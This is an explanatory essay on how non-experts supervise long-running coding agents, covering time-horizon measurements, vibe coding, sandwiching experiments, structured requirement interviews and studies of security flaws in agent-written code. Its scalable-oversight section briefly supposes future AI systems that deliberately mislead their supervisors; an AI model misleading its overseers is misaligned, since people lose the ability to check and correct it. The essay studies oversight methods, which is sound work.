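# How non-experts supervise long-running coding agents, and what guidance can make up for missing knowledge

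## What a non-expert can and cannot supervise

A coding agent is an AI system that plans software, edits files, runs commands and checks its own results with little human input. Professional programmers adopted these agents first, but people who cannot read code now also use them to build whole programs, such as a stock list for a shop, a members' register for a club or a booking site for a restaurant. These users describe the program in ordinary language and try out the result. The agent can therefore do work that they could not fully describe beforehand or inspect afterwards, and researchers disagree about what kind of help would keep them in charge.

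### What the agent does between two messages

A coding agent responds to a message with a long series of actions on a computer, whereas a chatbot replies with text. A large language model chooses the actions one at a time. Asked for a booking site, the agent will typically draw up a plan, pick a programming language and a database, write the files, install the software they depend on, start the program, read the error messages and edit the files again. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists setting up the environment, running the program, diagnosing errors and updating the code among the tasks agents do unaided. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the user hears anything. Each pass involves choices, most of which the agent and the user never discuss.

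METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon to track how much of this work agents can manage. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks, times them, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. In 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of the time, and found that the time horizon of the strongest models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving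 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), likewise reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The time horizon counts human working time, and according to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A job that takes a skilled person many hours is usually a long-horizon task, meaning a task of many dependent steps in which an early wrong choice is hard to undo. Length alone does not make a job long-horizon, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

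Dependent steps are hard because small error rates compound. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an error that spoils the result. If the agent repairs none of these errors, the chance of a sound result is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If it notices and repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Real errors are not independent, so this is only a sketch, but it fits the findings of the 2025 paper in which METR introduced the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

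An agent can repair only the errors it detects. Crashes and failed tests produce error messages, but a wrong guess about what the user wanted does not, so the agent keeps adding files that depend on it. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* that someone has to settle ambiguities before the model takes a course that is hard to reverse.

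METR's tasks largely leave this difficulty out, because they are self-contained, the instructions are complete, and a program can grade the result. METR reports that performance drops substantially when graders score the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. Work inside a real organisation is harder still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead the research group Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from the group, and none met its standard for an employee. So a time horizon shows how far an agent gets once somebody has written full instructions and built a reliable check, and a non-expert has usually done neither.

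### Vibe coding

In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working in which he accepted every change the AI proposed and no longer read the diffs, the listings of which lines have changed (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He pasted error messages back without comment. If a bug survived, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could readily follow, which he thought acceptable for throwaway weekend projects.

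The term "vibe coding" has since spread from weekend projects to much more serious work. It means making software by prompting and trying the result, without reading the code. Karpathy did this by choice. The following month, in a reply that Willison published, he wrote that he rarely worked entirely this way and more often still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. Someone who cannot read code does not have that option when a weekend project becomes the system that handles customers' payments.

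### The supervision gap

Ge and colleagues describe the human part in vibe coding as two abilities, which they write as functions. A person can be weak in either. The first, $H_{req}: D \to I$, turns the requirements of a domain $D$ into instructions $I$. The second, $H_{eval}: O \to \{0,1\} \times F$, takes an output $O$ and returns a verdict (accept or reject) and feedback $F$.

Zhou and colleagues define the supervision gap as the difference between what an agent can carry out and what its user can specify and check. They divide it into a specification gap, which comes from needs the user has not stated or does not know to state, and a verification gap, which comes from results the user cannot reliably check.

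A non-expert user here is someone who lacks knowledge needed to specify or judge the task at hand, whatever else they know. An accountant who has never programmed is a non-expert at building a bookkeeping program, despite having a great deal of domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the subject the program serves. A professional programmer who builds the same program without knowing the bookkeeping rules is also a non-expert, but for a different part of the job.

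Ignorance is also only one source of the weakness, which Zhou and colleagues call situational because users run short of time and concentration as well as expertise. Someone may know every constraint and still not have the afternoon it would take to write them all out. An engineer who approves four thousand changed lines in a minute supervises them about as well as someone who cannot read them, but the two need different help. An hour of patient questions might suit a small business owner who is new to software and would be useless to an engineer without an hour to spare.

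### A booking site for a restaurant

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a coding agent for a site where guests can book a table and pay a deposit. By the afternoon she has one, and everything she tries works. She books a table for four, sees the confirmation and finds the booking in her list.

Her instructions omit her refund rule, which is to return deposits in full up to 48 hours before the booking and keep them after that. She has applied it for years and did not think to write it down. The agent had to pick a rule itself, perhaps a refund at any time. This is the simplest kind of specification gap, because she knows the answer and could give it in a sentence. A clarifying question, in which the agent asks the user to settle something the instructions leave open, would be enough to close it.

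Two guests may try to book the last table on a Saturday night at the same moment. If the program checks whether the table is free and records the booking a little later, both checks can come back "free" before either booking is recorded, and both guests pay a deposit for the same table. Programmers call this fault a race condition and have standard ways to prevent it. The owner has never heard of it, so she does not know to ask what the site will do. This is again a gap in specification, but she could not close it by thinking harder about what she wants. Somebody else has to raise the matter, preferably in terms of guests and tables. She may well have a view then, because whom to seat and what to offer the other guest are questions about running a restaurant. She also has trouble verifying the site, because she will never make two bookings at the same instant while clicking through it alone,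 and the fault can stay hidden until a busy evening.

The guests' phone numbers are an example of the verification gap on its own. The owner wants them private, and a competent agent should know that without being told. But she cannot tell by clicking through the site whether strangers can read them. When she is logged in, her browser fetches the guest list from an address on the server. If the server does not check who is asking, anyone who finds that address can fetch the list too. The site looks the same to her whether or not the server checks, and asking her more about what she wants would not help her find out.

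### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people could not do or judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on future systems that may know things people do not or may mislead them on purpose. Supervising such systems was hard to study in 2022 because no system broadly exceeded human abilities, and if one had, nobody would have been qualified to grade an attempt to supervise it.

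They work around this with an experiment called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another.

- The non-experts understand what the task is for and want it done well, but they lack some knowledge or skill that they would need to do it or to judge the model's work. They try to get reliable work out of the model with whatever method of supervision is on trial.
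- The model has most of the ability that the task requires. Nobody can take for granted that it will use that ability as the non-experts intend.
- The experts can judge the result, and they come in only at the end. Until then the non-experts may not consult them, or even read anything they have written.

The experts then compare the outcome with what their own careful supervision would have achieved. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can eventually rely on it where no expert exists.

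Bowman and colleagues ran a small first trial in which participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot they could question freely. One group had exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. The other had questions about short stories of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and got five minutes for each. With the chatbot's help, participants beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. This is slight evidence, because each group had only five members, the analysis excludes one from each who did too well unaided, and an answer key took the place of experts. The short-story half still supports the point about time, since those questions needed no special knowledge and only the time limit made the participants non-experts.

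Sandwiching suits coding agents because all three parties are easy to find. The restaurant owner is the non-expert, the agent is the capable model, and a software engineer can review the finished site. The engineer is needed because a method of supervision might make the owner happier without making the site any sounder, and she could not tell the difference herself. Unlike with the exam questions, part of the right answer, such as the refund rule, exists only in the owner's head, so whoever grades the site has to know what she intended.

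Zhou and colleagues handle this by fixing the intended requirements in advance. They mainly grade a requirements document, a written account of what a program must do (research papers call it a PRD, for product requirements document), because reviewing a whole codebase takes far more expertise and makes it easy to confuse coding faults with misunderstood wishes. The alignment score is the share of the user's intended requirements that a document or program satisfies, so a document that meets eight of ten requirements scores 0.8. In their large-scale runs, a simulated user (a language model given a hidden goal and told to answer as a user would) replaces the owner, and an AI judge (a language model that grades results against a list of criteria) replaces the engineer.

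Researchers disagree about where non-experts most need help. Some think users mostly need help saying what they want, which structured questions can provide before the work begins, such as the tree of small choices that Zhou and colleagues put to the user. Others think the harder part is deciding whether to trust what the agent built. There is also a case for relying on what users already know, since a business owner who understands bookings, deposits and no-shows may be able to steer an agent well without learning any computing. Evidence can at least narrow the disagreement over whether knowledge of the problem matters more than knowledge of computing, and whether an agent should ask questions before it starts or as doubts come up. The same is true of whether any guidance can help the owner with a question about simultaneous bookings that she can't answer, and whether her reactions could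 train the agent to ask better ones. Some of the evidence comes from simulated users, so it also matters whether a language model given the full list of requirements behaves like an owner who has never written hers down.

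## The view that users need help saying what they want

Zhou and colleagues make the fullest case for a system that draws out the user's intent before a coding agent writes anything. Their reason is that the agent builds on its early guesses. If the restaurant owner discovers from her accounts a month later that the site refunds every deposit, the agent has to change the payment code, the booking records and the confirmation emails, and she has already lost a month of deposits.

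Most earlier methods of scalable oversight start after the user has said what they want. In AI critique, a second model looks for faults in the first model's output. In debate, two models argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. Amplification breaks a task that is too hard for a person into parts the person can handle. Zhou and colleagues point out that these methods mostly evaluate, divide or contest outputs and do little to shape what the user asks for. Their own method also breaks a hard problem into parts, but the problem is working out what the user wants.

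For this to work, the owner must be able to recognise the right answer among several, even when she could not have written it herself. This is plausible for a refund rule but less plausible for a database setting. The model must also be able to list the decisions a booking site involves, because she cannot. Neither condition requires her to learn any computing.

### From a short request to a requirements document

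The method turns a request of a few sentences into a requirements document, which the user can then give to a coding agent. Language models plan the interview, conduct it and write up the results.

1. A model prompted to act as a senior product director turns the request into a tree of topics. The top level always has the same five branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), user experience, and business rules. Each branch divides into narrower topics, with a description and a list of likely features. The prompt tells the model to fill out a vague request with what it knows of the industry, so matters that the user never mentioned can enter the plan here.
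2. The system walks through the tree depth-first. It goes down one branch to the first unfinished topic, deals with that, and completes the whole branch before it starts the next. Related questions therefore come close together.
3. An interviewing model discusses that topic and no other. It asks closed questions, in which the user picks an option or ranks several, and the user attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. Its instructions are to raise only the essential choices, and to settle a matter itself where the user has already been clear or where it knows the best answer.
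4. Two other replies are possible. "DontCare" means that the question falls outside what matters to the user, and the interviewer skips it or tries another angle. "DontKnow" means that the question was too technical, and the interviewer has to explain it in plainer terms. An answer with low confidence also calls for more explanation and firmer guidance.
5. When the topic is settled, the interviewer writes a short specification of what the user decided. The system stores this summary at the node and marks the topic as done.
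6. Another model reads the stored summaries and revises the rest of the tree. It may add, delete or rewrite topics that are still open. It must leave finished topics alone, keep the five main branches unless the user asks otherwise, and hold the plan to roughly its original size.
7. Once no open topics remain, a last model merges the summaries into the requirements document. Its instructions forbid it to add features or drop any.

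The flow of information is easier to see in symbols. Let $q$ be the user's request, $v_k$ the $k$-th topic, $P_k$ the summary stored for it, and $T_k$ the tree after that topic is done. Then

$$P_k = \text{Interview}(q, T_{k-1}, v_k), \qquad T_k = \text{Revise}(q, T_{k-1}, P_1, \dots, P_k), \qquad D = \text{Write}(q, P_1, \dots, P_n).$$

An early answer influences later questions through the revised tree. Zhou and colleagues call this influence preference propagation. The conversations affect the final document $D$ only through the summaries, and nobody goes back to a conversation to check whether its summary left something out or misread an answer.

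### Two topics from the restaurant site

Suppose the tree for the restaurant owner has "table availability" and "deposits" among its core functions. The interviewer begins with availability and asks whether guests should choose a particular table or only a time and a party size. The owner picks the second option, with a confidence of 0.9.

The interviewer then asks whether the database should lock a record during checkout. She does not know, so it rephrases the question in terms of guests and tables. If two parties want the last table on Saturday at the same moment, should it go to whoever pays first, or should the site hold it for ten minutes for whoever clicked first? She has seen guests fumble for a card, so she chooses the hold, with a confidence of 0.7. She does not care how the site formats its activity log, so the interviewer moves on. The summary records that guests choose a time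 and a party size, that the site holds the table for ten minutes, and that two parties can never pay for the same one. In the revision, the tree loses a subtopic on drawing a floor plan, which she no longer needs, and gains one on what to offer the party that missed out.

Under "deposits", the interviewer asks when guests should get their money back: always, up to 24 hours before the booking, up to 48 hours before, or never. She picks 48 hours, with a confidence of 1. The revision then changes a later topic on reminder emails. A reminder the day before the booking would reach guests after the refund deadline, so the options she sees for that topic start at three days before.

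The refund rule took one question, but the last table took more, because the topic had to be in the tree, the interviewer had to translate it, and the owner had to have an opinion once she understood it. She might also never have heard of the issue, because a model that treats simultaneous bookings as a technical problem with a standard solution may apply that solution without asking. That would be a fine way to prevent the double booking, but the model would also have decided, without her, how long a guest may hold a table.

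### When the right answer is not among the options

Closed questions are easy to answer, but they limit the user to the options the model offers. One of Zhou and colleagues' worked cases shows how this can go wrong, although they present it as an example of normal progress.

The request is for a Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru and the rest of Latin America. The document that describes what the user is supposed to want is modelled on the site of La República, a Peruvian newspaper. It lists four core functions (news channels, live video, a fact-checking service and data journalism) and describes fact-checking as a source of the site's competitive advantage.

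The first topic is product positioning. The user ranks professionals who follow public affairs as the most important readers, general readers second and young activists last. The interviewer then asks where the site should invest to build a competitive advantage and offers four options: data-driven journalism, investigative reporting, expert analysis and comparisons between countries. Fact-checking is not on the list. The user picks data-driven journalism with a confidence of 0.9, a sensible choice among the four. The stored summary makes data journalism the site's core focus and adds a slogan about data and some hiring advice, neither of which the user had mentioned. The revision then deletes a topic on market analysis.

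The damage may be small here, since the original tree also lists fact-checking tools under a later topic on reviewing content. But the user's confidence did not reveal that an option was missing. The interviewer's prompt suggests asking, when needed, whether the directions offered cover what the user cares about. Here, that question would have been more useful than another set of choices. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that accumulated preferences can amplify an early misunderstanding until the system settles on the wrong goal.

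### The test on 37 websites

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues built 37 cases from real websites. Each case pairs a short, vague request with a full requirements document that represents what the user wants. For example, one request asks for a place where people without technical skills can find attractive website templates. The hidden document describes a directory of more than 300 templates, with filters by industry, live previews and a guided import.

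A simulated user has the hidden document and plays an entrepreneur with a strong business vision who cannot write code or understand technical terms. It must answer from the document, admit when it does not understand a question, and say it does not care when asked about anything the document does not cover. It may not closely resemble a real user.

For the grading, a language model breaks the hidden document into a list of single requirements. An AI judge then looks for each of them in the new document and awards 1 if the document states it, 0.5 if the document mentions it without enough detail, and 0 if it is absent. With $n$ requirements and a mark $s_i$ for each, the alignment score is

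$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad s_i \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}.$$

A document that fully states 20 of 40 requirements and touches on another 10 scores (20 + 5)/40, or 0.625. Unwanted features don't lower the score, so the restaurant's document would score the same if it included a loyalty scheme, a wine shop and a staff rota that the owner never asked for. The score therefore rewards coverage, which suits a method that goes through every part of a long plan. The five main branches of the tree are also the five parts into which the judge sorts the document before marking it, so the interview covers every part that counts towards the grade.

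The experiments compared the tree method with two alternatives on each of three models. In one, a coding agent received the initial request and wrote a requirements document without further contact with the user. In the other, the model talked freely with the simulated user over several turns, without the tree or the instructions on how to ask.

| Model | Coding agent alone | Free dialogue | Tree method | Gain over free dialogue | Gain over agent alone |
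|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% | 19% |

The tree scored highest on all three models, which is the best evidence for the method. The scores only weakly support the abstract's description of the resulting documents as expert-level, since even the best average, 0.670 with GPT-5, is about a third below full marks.

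Two ablations, tests that remove or weaken one part of a system to see what it contributed, help show where the gain comes from. When Zhou and colleagues kept the closed questions but removed the tree and its revisions, the score for the second part of the document, on core functions, rose by 4.7% over free dialogue. When they restored the tree but had o4-mini, a smaller model, revise it, the score for that part rose by 11.7%. The tree contributed more than the question format did, whether the 11.7% is measured from free dialogue or from the version with only closed questions. The o4-mini result also makes it unlikely that the gain comes simply from having a strong model revise the plan.

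To test whether better documents lead to better programs, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, build websites from the documents, this time running the newer model Claude Opus 4.5. The AI judge gave the baseline sites 0.338 and the sites from the tree method 0.656, which is nearly double and a wider gap than any in the table. Perhaps a coding agent builds what a document spells out and skips what it only mentions, so a feature that earned half marks in the document earns zero on the site. The comparison suggests that the tree method's advantage carries over to the finished site. But it only covers whether the intended features are present, and a site could have every feature the owner listed and still let strangers read her guests' phone numbers.

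### What the 54% compares

The abstract reports a 54% improvement in alignment. This is the gain over free dialogue on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.359 to 0.554, and is the most favourable of the six comparisons in the table. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper for 2026 under a slightly longer title, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, with the same figure in the abstract.

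The comparison is favourable mainly because free dialogue did so badly on that model, scoring well below the coding agent that never spoke to the user. Talking to the user also made the document slightly worse on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only GPT-5 gained from it, by about 5%. Plausibly, an agent working alone fills the document with everything such a site usually has, and much of that happens to be right, whereas a model that has just talked to the user includes only what came up. A vague user and an aimless interviewer may not bring up much. The drop may not come from the dialogue alone, because one setup is a full coding agent and the other is a bare model.

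The last column of the table is more useful for someone who would otherwise type a request into a coding agent and wait. The tree scored about 19% higher than Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and about 4% higher than Claude Code. On a site with 40 intended requirements, the gain amounts to about eight more requirements with GPT-5, between three and four with Gemini, and less than one with Claude. With only 37 cases, the difference with Claude could easily be due to chance. Averaged over the three models, the tree scored 0.61, the agents alone 0.51 and free dialogue 0.48.

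The size of the headline also depends on how one averages. Zhou and colleagues give a score for each of the five parts of the document as well as an overall score. For Gemini, the plain mean of the five part scores rises by 31% between free dialogue and the tree, against 54% for the overall score. Both can be correct if the overall score counts every requirement equally, because a part with many requirements then weighs more:

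$$A = \sum_{m=1}^{5} \frac{n_m}{n} A_m \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \bar{A} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} A_m,$$

where part $m$ has $n_m$ requirements and score $A_m$.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a document has 20 requirements on core functions and 5 on business rules. Free dialogue meets 7 of the 20 and 3 of the 5, and the tree meets 12 of the 20 and the same 3 of the 5. The score for core functions rises from 0.35 to 0.60 and the score for business rules stays at 0.60, so their plain mean rises from 0.475 to 0.60, or 26%. Counted by requirement, the score rises from 10 out of 25 to 15 out of 25, or 50%. The second figure is larger because all the improvement was in the longer part.

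Weighting by requirement is reasonable, since a user with twenty needs in one area and five in another probably cares about all twenty-five. It is less reasonable if the longer list consists of trivial items. In the tables for their training experiments, Zhou and colleagues report averages that match the unweighted mean of the five parts, so the percentages in the two halves of the paper are not directly comparable.

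### Other tests of free and structured interviews

Separate research on requirements interviews supports the general idea. Software analysts traditionally interview the client before anyone builds anything, and researchers have begun using language models as the analyst. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models conduct these interviews, using 101 website projects. Each project starts with an incomplete request, such as one for a site to search stocks and generate reports, and a simulated user has a list of the requirements the request leaves out. The model asks one question at a time, for at most 20 turns. Its score is the share of the missing requirements that its questions uncover.

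Seven models did poorly when left to interview as they liked. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 found 13%, although it used nearly all of its 20 turns in almost every interview, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8%, stopping after about six turns. The models rarely asked about visual style, so they uncovered almost none of those preferences. When the experimenters had the models reason step by step before each question, the models asked useful questions earlier, but most did not uncover more requirements. DeepSeek V3.2 stopped after about half as many turns as before, and its share fell to 19%.

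These numbers make it less surprising that free dialogue helped so little in Zhou and colleagues' study. A capable model can still interview users poorly. It may ask 20 questions without reaching what the user has left out, or stop after only six.

The same research group then built its own interviewer, OntoAgent, which also uses a tree. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree with three levels. The top level holds the broad aspects of a website (interaction, content and style), the second holds functions such as login or search, and the third holds details such as how to sort search results. A language model fills in the two lower levels from descriptions of other websites before any interview begins, so OntoAgent starts with a general list of what websites tend to need. Zhou and colleagues instead build a new tree for every request.

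OntoAgent ranks the interview topics by their relevance to the request and reranks them after each answer. If the user says that the site needs no login, OntoAgent drops every question about logins. After several fruitless questions on one aspect, it asks whether anything else about that aspect matters, and stops asking about it if the answer is no.

Running on GPT-5.1, OntoAgent found 69% of the hidden requirements in the 101 projects. The same model found 13% when it interviewed freely with a plain prompt. Adding the tree alone raised the share to 41%, then the initial ranking raised it to 58%, the re-ranking to 64% and the pruning of branches to 69%. With six other models in place of GPT-5.1, OntoAgent found between 55% and 68%. Those models differ widely in how well they interview unaided, so OntoAgent's structure seems to account for much of its performance.

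But Jin and colleagues also tried better prompts without a tree. A short instruction to behave like a professional interviewer raised the share to 39%, and a prompt built around common interviewers' mistakes raised it to 52%. Prompting alone quadrupled the score, and the tree system raised it by another third. Zhou and colleagues created their free-dialogue baseline by removing the instructions on how to conduct the conversation, so some of their 54% may reflect more careful interviewing rather than the tree. Their ablation with closed questions partly addresses this, but they did not report results for a free-form interviewer with the best prompt they could write.

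OntoAgent's lead should also be discounted, because its three top-level aspects are the same three categories the test uses for its hidden requirements. Its tree always has a branch for style, so it asks about style, and it gained most over the best prompt there (55% against 17%). On content, the best prompt did as well as OntoAgent. OntoAgent also learned its tree from descriptions in the same collection of website projects as the test cases, although the two sets do not overlap. Six people who played the client in real interviews rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7 and the best prompt's at 5.11, but all six were students with a background in software engineering, who could easily answer a question about sorting rules.

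Together, the experiments are good evidence that an interviewer with a list of topics finds more than one without. How much more depends heavily on who wrote the questions for the interviewer without the list. On this evidence, a gain of a fifth to a third over a decent alternative is more realistic than 54%, and the gain could be close to zero with a model that guesses well.

### Coding agents that already ask

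The coding agents in the comparison could not ask questions. Zhou and colleagues ran each one in a sealed software environment that accepted its actions automatically, because they could not simulate a user who replies over several turns there. The 4% and 19% figures therefore compare holding an interview with holding none.

Today's coding agents can ask the user questions. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a tool that lets Claude ask multiple-choice questions when a task has several valid approaches. Such questions are especially common in plan mode, in which the agent works out a plan before it changes anything. Google added a plan mode to Gemini CLI in March 2026. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) explain in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* that the agent can read files but not alter them in this mode, and that it asks questions to clarify the user's goals before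 it proposes a strategy. A user named jon.power suggested a plan mode for OpenAI's agent Codex in *Plan Mode in Codex. Similar to Claude code*. A reply on the company's forum explained that users could already get this behaviour by asking for it in the prompt.

These features include one part of the method, closed questions before the work begins, but not necessarily its fixed coverage of five areas, its stored summaries or its revisions. An agent in plan mode asks when it notices that a request has several good answers, and it may not notice this in the restaurant owner's request. Refunding a deposit at any time is an ordinary rule, so the agent could adopt it without seeing a choice. An interviewer that has "deposits" on its list is more likely to ask. This is an argument for the tree, but only a comparison with an agent that can question the user would show how much the tree helps.

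The models have also changed since 2025, when GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Newer models may infer more of what a restaurant needs from the same short request, which would shrink the advantage of asking. The small gain on Claude, whose agent did best unaided, suggests this, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Newer models may also write better questions and suggest better options. But an agent can't infer facts such as this owner's rule that she keeps the deposit after 48 hours. Somebody has to ask her, or she has to notice the mistake when she tries the site.

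## The view that users need help checking what was built

Suppose the interview goes perfectly, and the restaurant owner ends up with a requirements document that covers everything she cares about, including that only staff may see guests' phone numbers. She still can't tell from the document whether the agent built what she asked for, and she can't read the code to check.

The owner can tell when an interview has gone well, because she reads the document and finds her refund rule in it. But a site the agent has built well looks much the same to her as one it has built badly. This is the best argument that the verification gap is the harder one to close.

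Trying the site out catches some faults. If a fault spoils one booking in a thousand and she makes 50 test bookings, her chance of seeing it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. A restaurant that takes 200 bookings a week will run into it about every five weeks. She could still find it by making many more test bookings, or by having a program make them for her. The unprotected guest list is harder to find, because no number of test bookings would reveal it.

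She also has to check again after every change, even though she states her refund rule only once. If she later asks for gift vouchers, the agent may rewrite the payment code to add them, and her earlier tests of the deposits will then be little evidence that deposits still work.

### Who checks, and how

Most people who vibe code know that the result may be unsound. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 of them in three groups of 54: non-developers with no programming training, novices who had done some coursework or small projects, and professionals. The three groups gave similar answers to every question about the quality of AI-generated code.

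Their answers about checking differed more. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often". Non-developers tended to say they checked less often, and were the only group in which anyone answered "never". Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception-action gap, meaning that people at every level of experience are aware of the risks, but their ability to address them depends on experience.

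The table gives the median answers to some of the survey's statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I trust code I don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| When there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
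| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two rows show a statistically significant difference. The other five statements about checking, two of which are in the table, show none. So non-developers report being stuck more often than professionals when something goes wrong, but not being much more careless. Practice seems to matter. Once the researchers allowed for how much people code without AI, and for how long and how heavily they had used AI, a person's group no longer predicted how often they checked. People who coded more without AI checked more often. But nearly half of the non-developers never code without AI, so it's hard to separate practice from training in this survey.

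Fawzy and colleagues offer the perception-action gap as a hypothesis, because the survey relies on what people say they do. Respondents may also mean different things by "checking". A professional who always checks code may be reading it, while a non-developer who often checks may be clicking around the finished program. If so, the real difference is larger than the answers suggest. Fewer than a third of the non-developers made web or mobile apps, so the survey is only partly about people who direct an agent through a whole program.

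An earlier review by the same researchers is more pessimistic, but its figures deserve less weight. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, forum posts, articles and similar sources. Of the 132 accounts that concerned checking, 36% described skipping it, 18% trusting the code without question, 10% handing the checking back to the AI, and 29% testing or editing by hand. But the selection rules favoured sources that described little or no testing, and excluded experienced developers who supervised the AI critically and skipped nothing. So although the review is good evidence of how people avoid checking, its percentages are a poor guide to how many people do.

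### Flaws that don't show in use

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much users miss if they only try a program out. The researchers started with 150 known security flaws in real software. For each flaw, they removed the code around it and had coding agents rewrite that code from a description of what it had to do, which never mentioned security. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. Two hidden sets of tests then checked whether the program worked and attacked it while it was running.

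The six agents got between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks working. The best of them, which ran on Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in between 16.4% and 24.7%. At least 65% of each agent's working solutions were therefore open to attack. One of Wu and colleagues' examples is a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder, a flaw that importing ordinary documents would not reveal.

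Every task behind these figures comes from a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so the figures don't mean that three-quarters of ordinary programs are insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which is also based on real vulnerabilities, similarly reports that more than 70% of the agents' working code had flaws an attacker could exploit.

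Someone who favors better questions could object that Wu and colleagues deliberately left security out of the descriptions. The objection has some force because the agents almost never guarded against weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, and the owner's rule about who may see phone numbers looks like such a policy. A good interview might prevent some of these flaws. But even the smallest tasks had descriptions of about 250 lines, far more than the owner would ever write, and that detail about functions did not produce secure code.

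Software already in use has the same problem. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live web applications with public source code, of which AI agents had written at least 90%. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Roughly two-thirds were of high or critical severity. Broken access control, the fault in the owner's guest list, was one of the most common kinds. It also exposed a large amount of customer information on a healthcare provider's platform.

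An audit this thorough might find flaws in most small websites, so we can't conclude from the 91% that AI-written sites are worse than others. Some of the builders were probably programmers, since the researchers selected applications by the traces agents leave in a project's history. Deng and colleagues found that asking the agent for production-ready software, which an owner could do in one sentence, reduced the flaws. Giving it a security-hardened setup also reduced them, but neither step removed the risk.

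A much cruder test gives lower numbers. The security company RedAccess looked for publicly accessible web applications made with four popular tools. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) puts the total at about 380,000 applications and other items, with sensitive corporate information in about 5,000. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* describes the 5,000 differently, as applications with practically no access control, of which close to 2,000 seemed to expose private data. Either way, the share is around 1% or less, far below 91%, because RedAccess counted sites that were open to any visitor, whereas Deng and colleagues also counted flaws that take some skill to exploit.

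### How experienced developers check

A programmer could read the code for the user, but programmers who work with agents often don't read all of it themselves. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work at least weekly, most with seven or more years of programming experience. Some read everything, and one said he approved every single line, but more often the developers used shortcuts.

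Many users judged the agent's work by its plan, which is much shorter than the code, assuming the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when it used a tool or language they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line, and it all looked fine to him.

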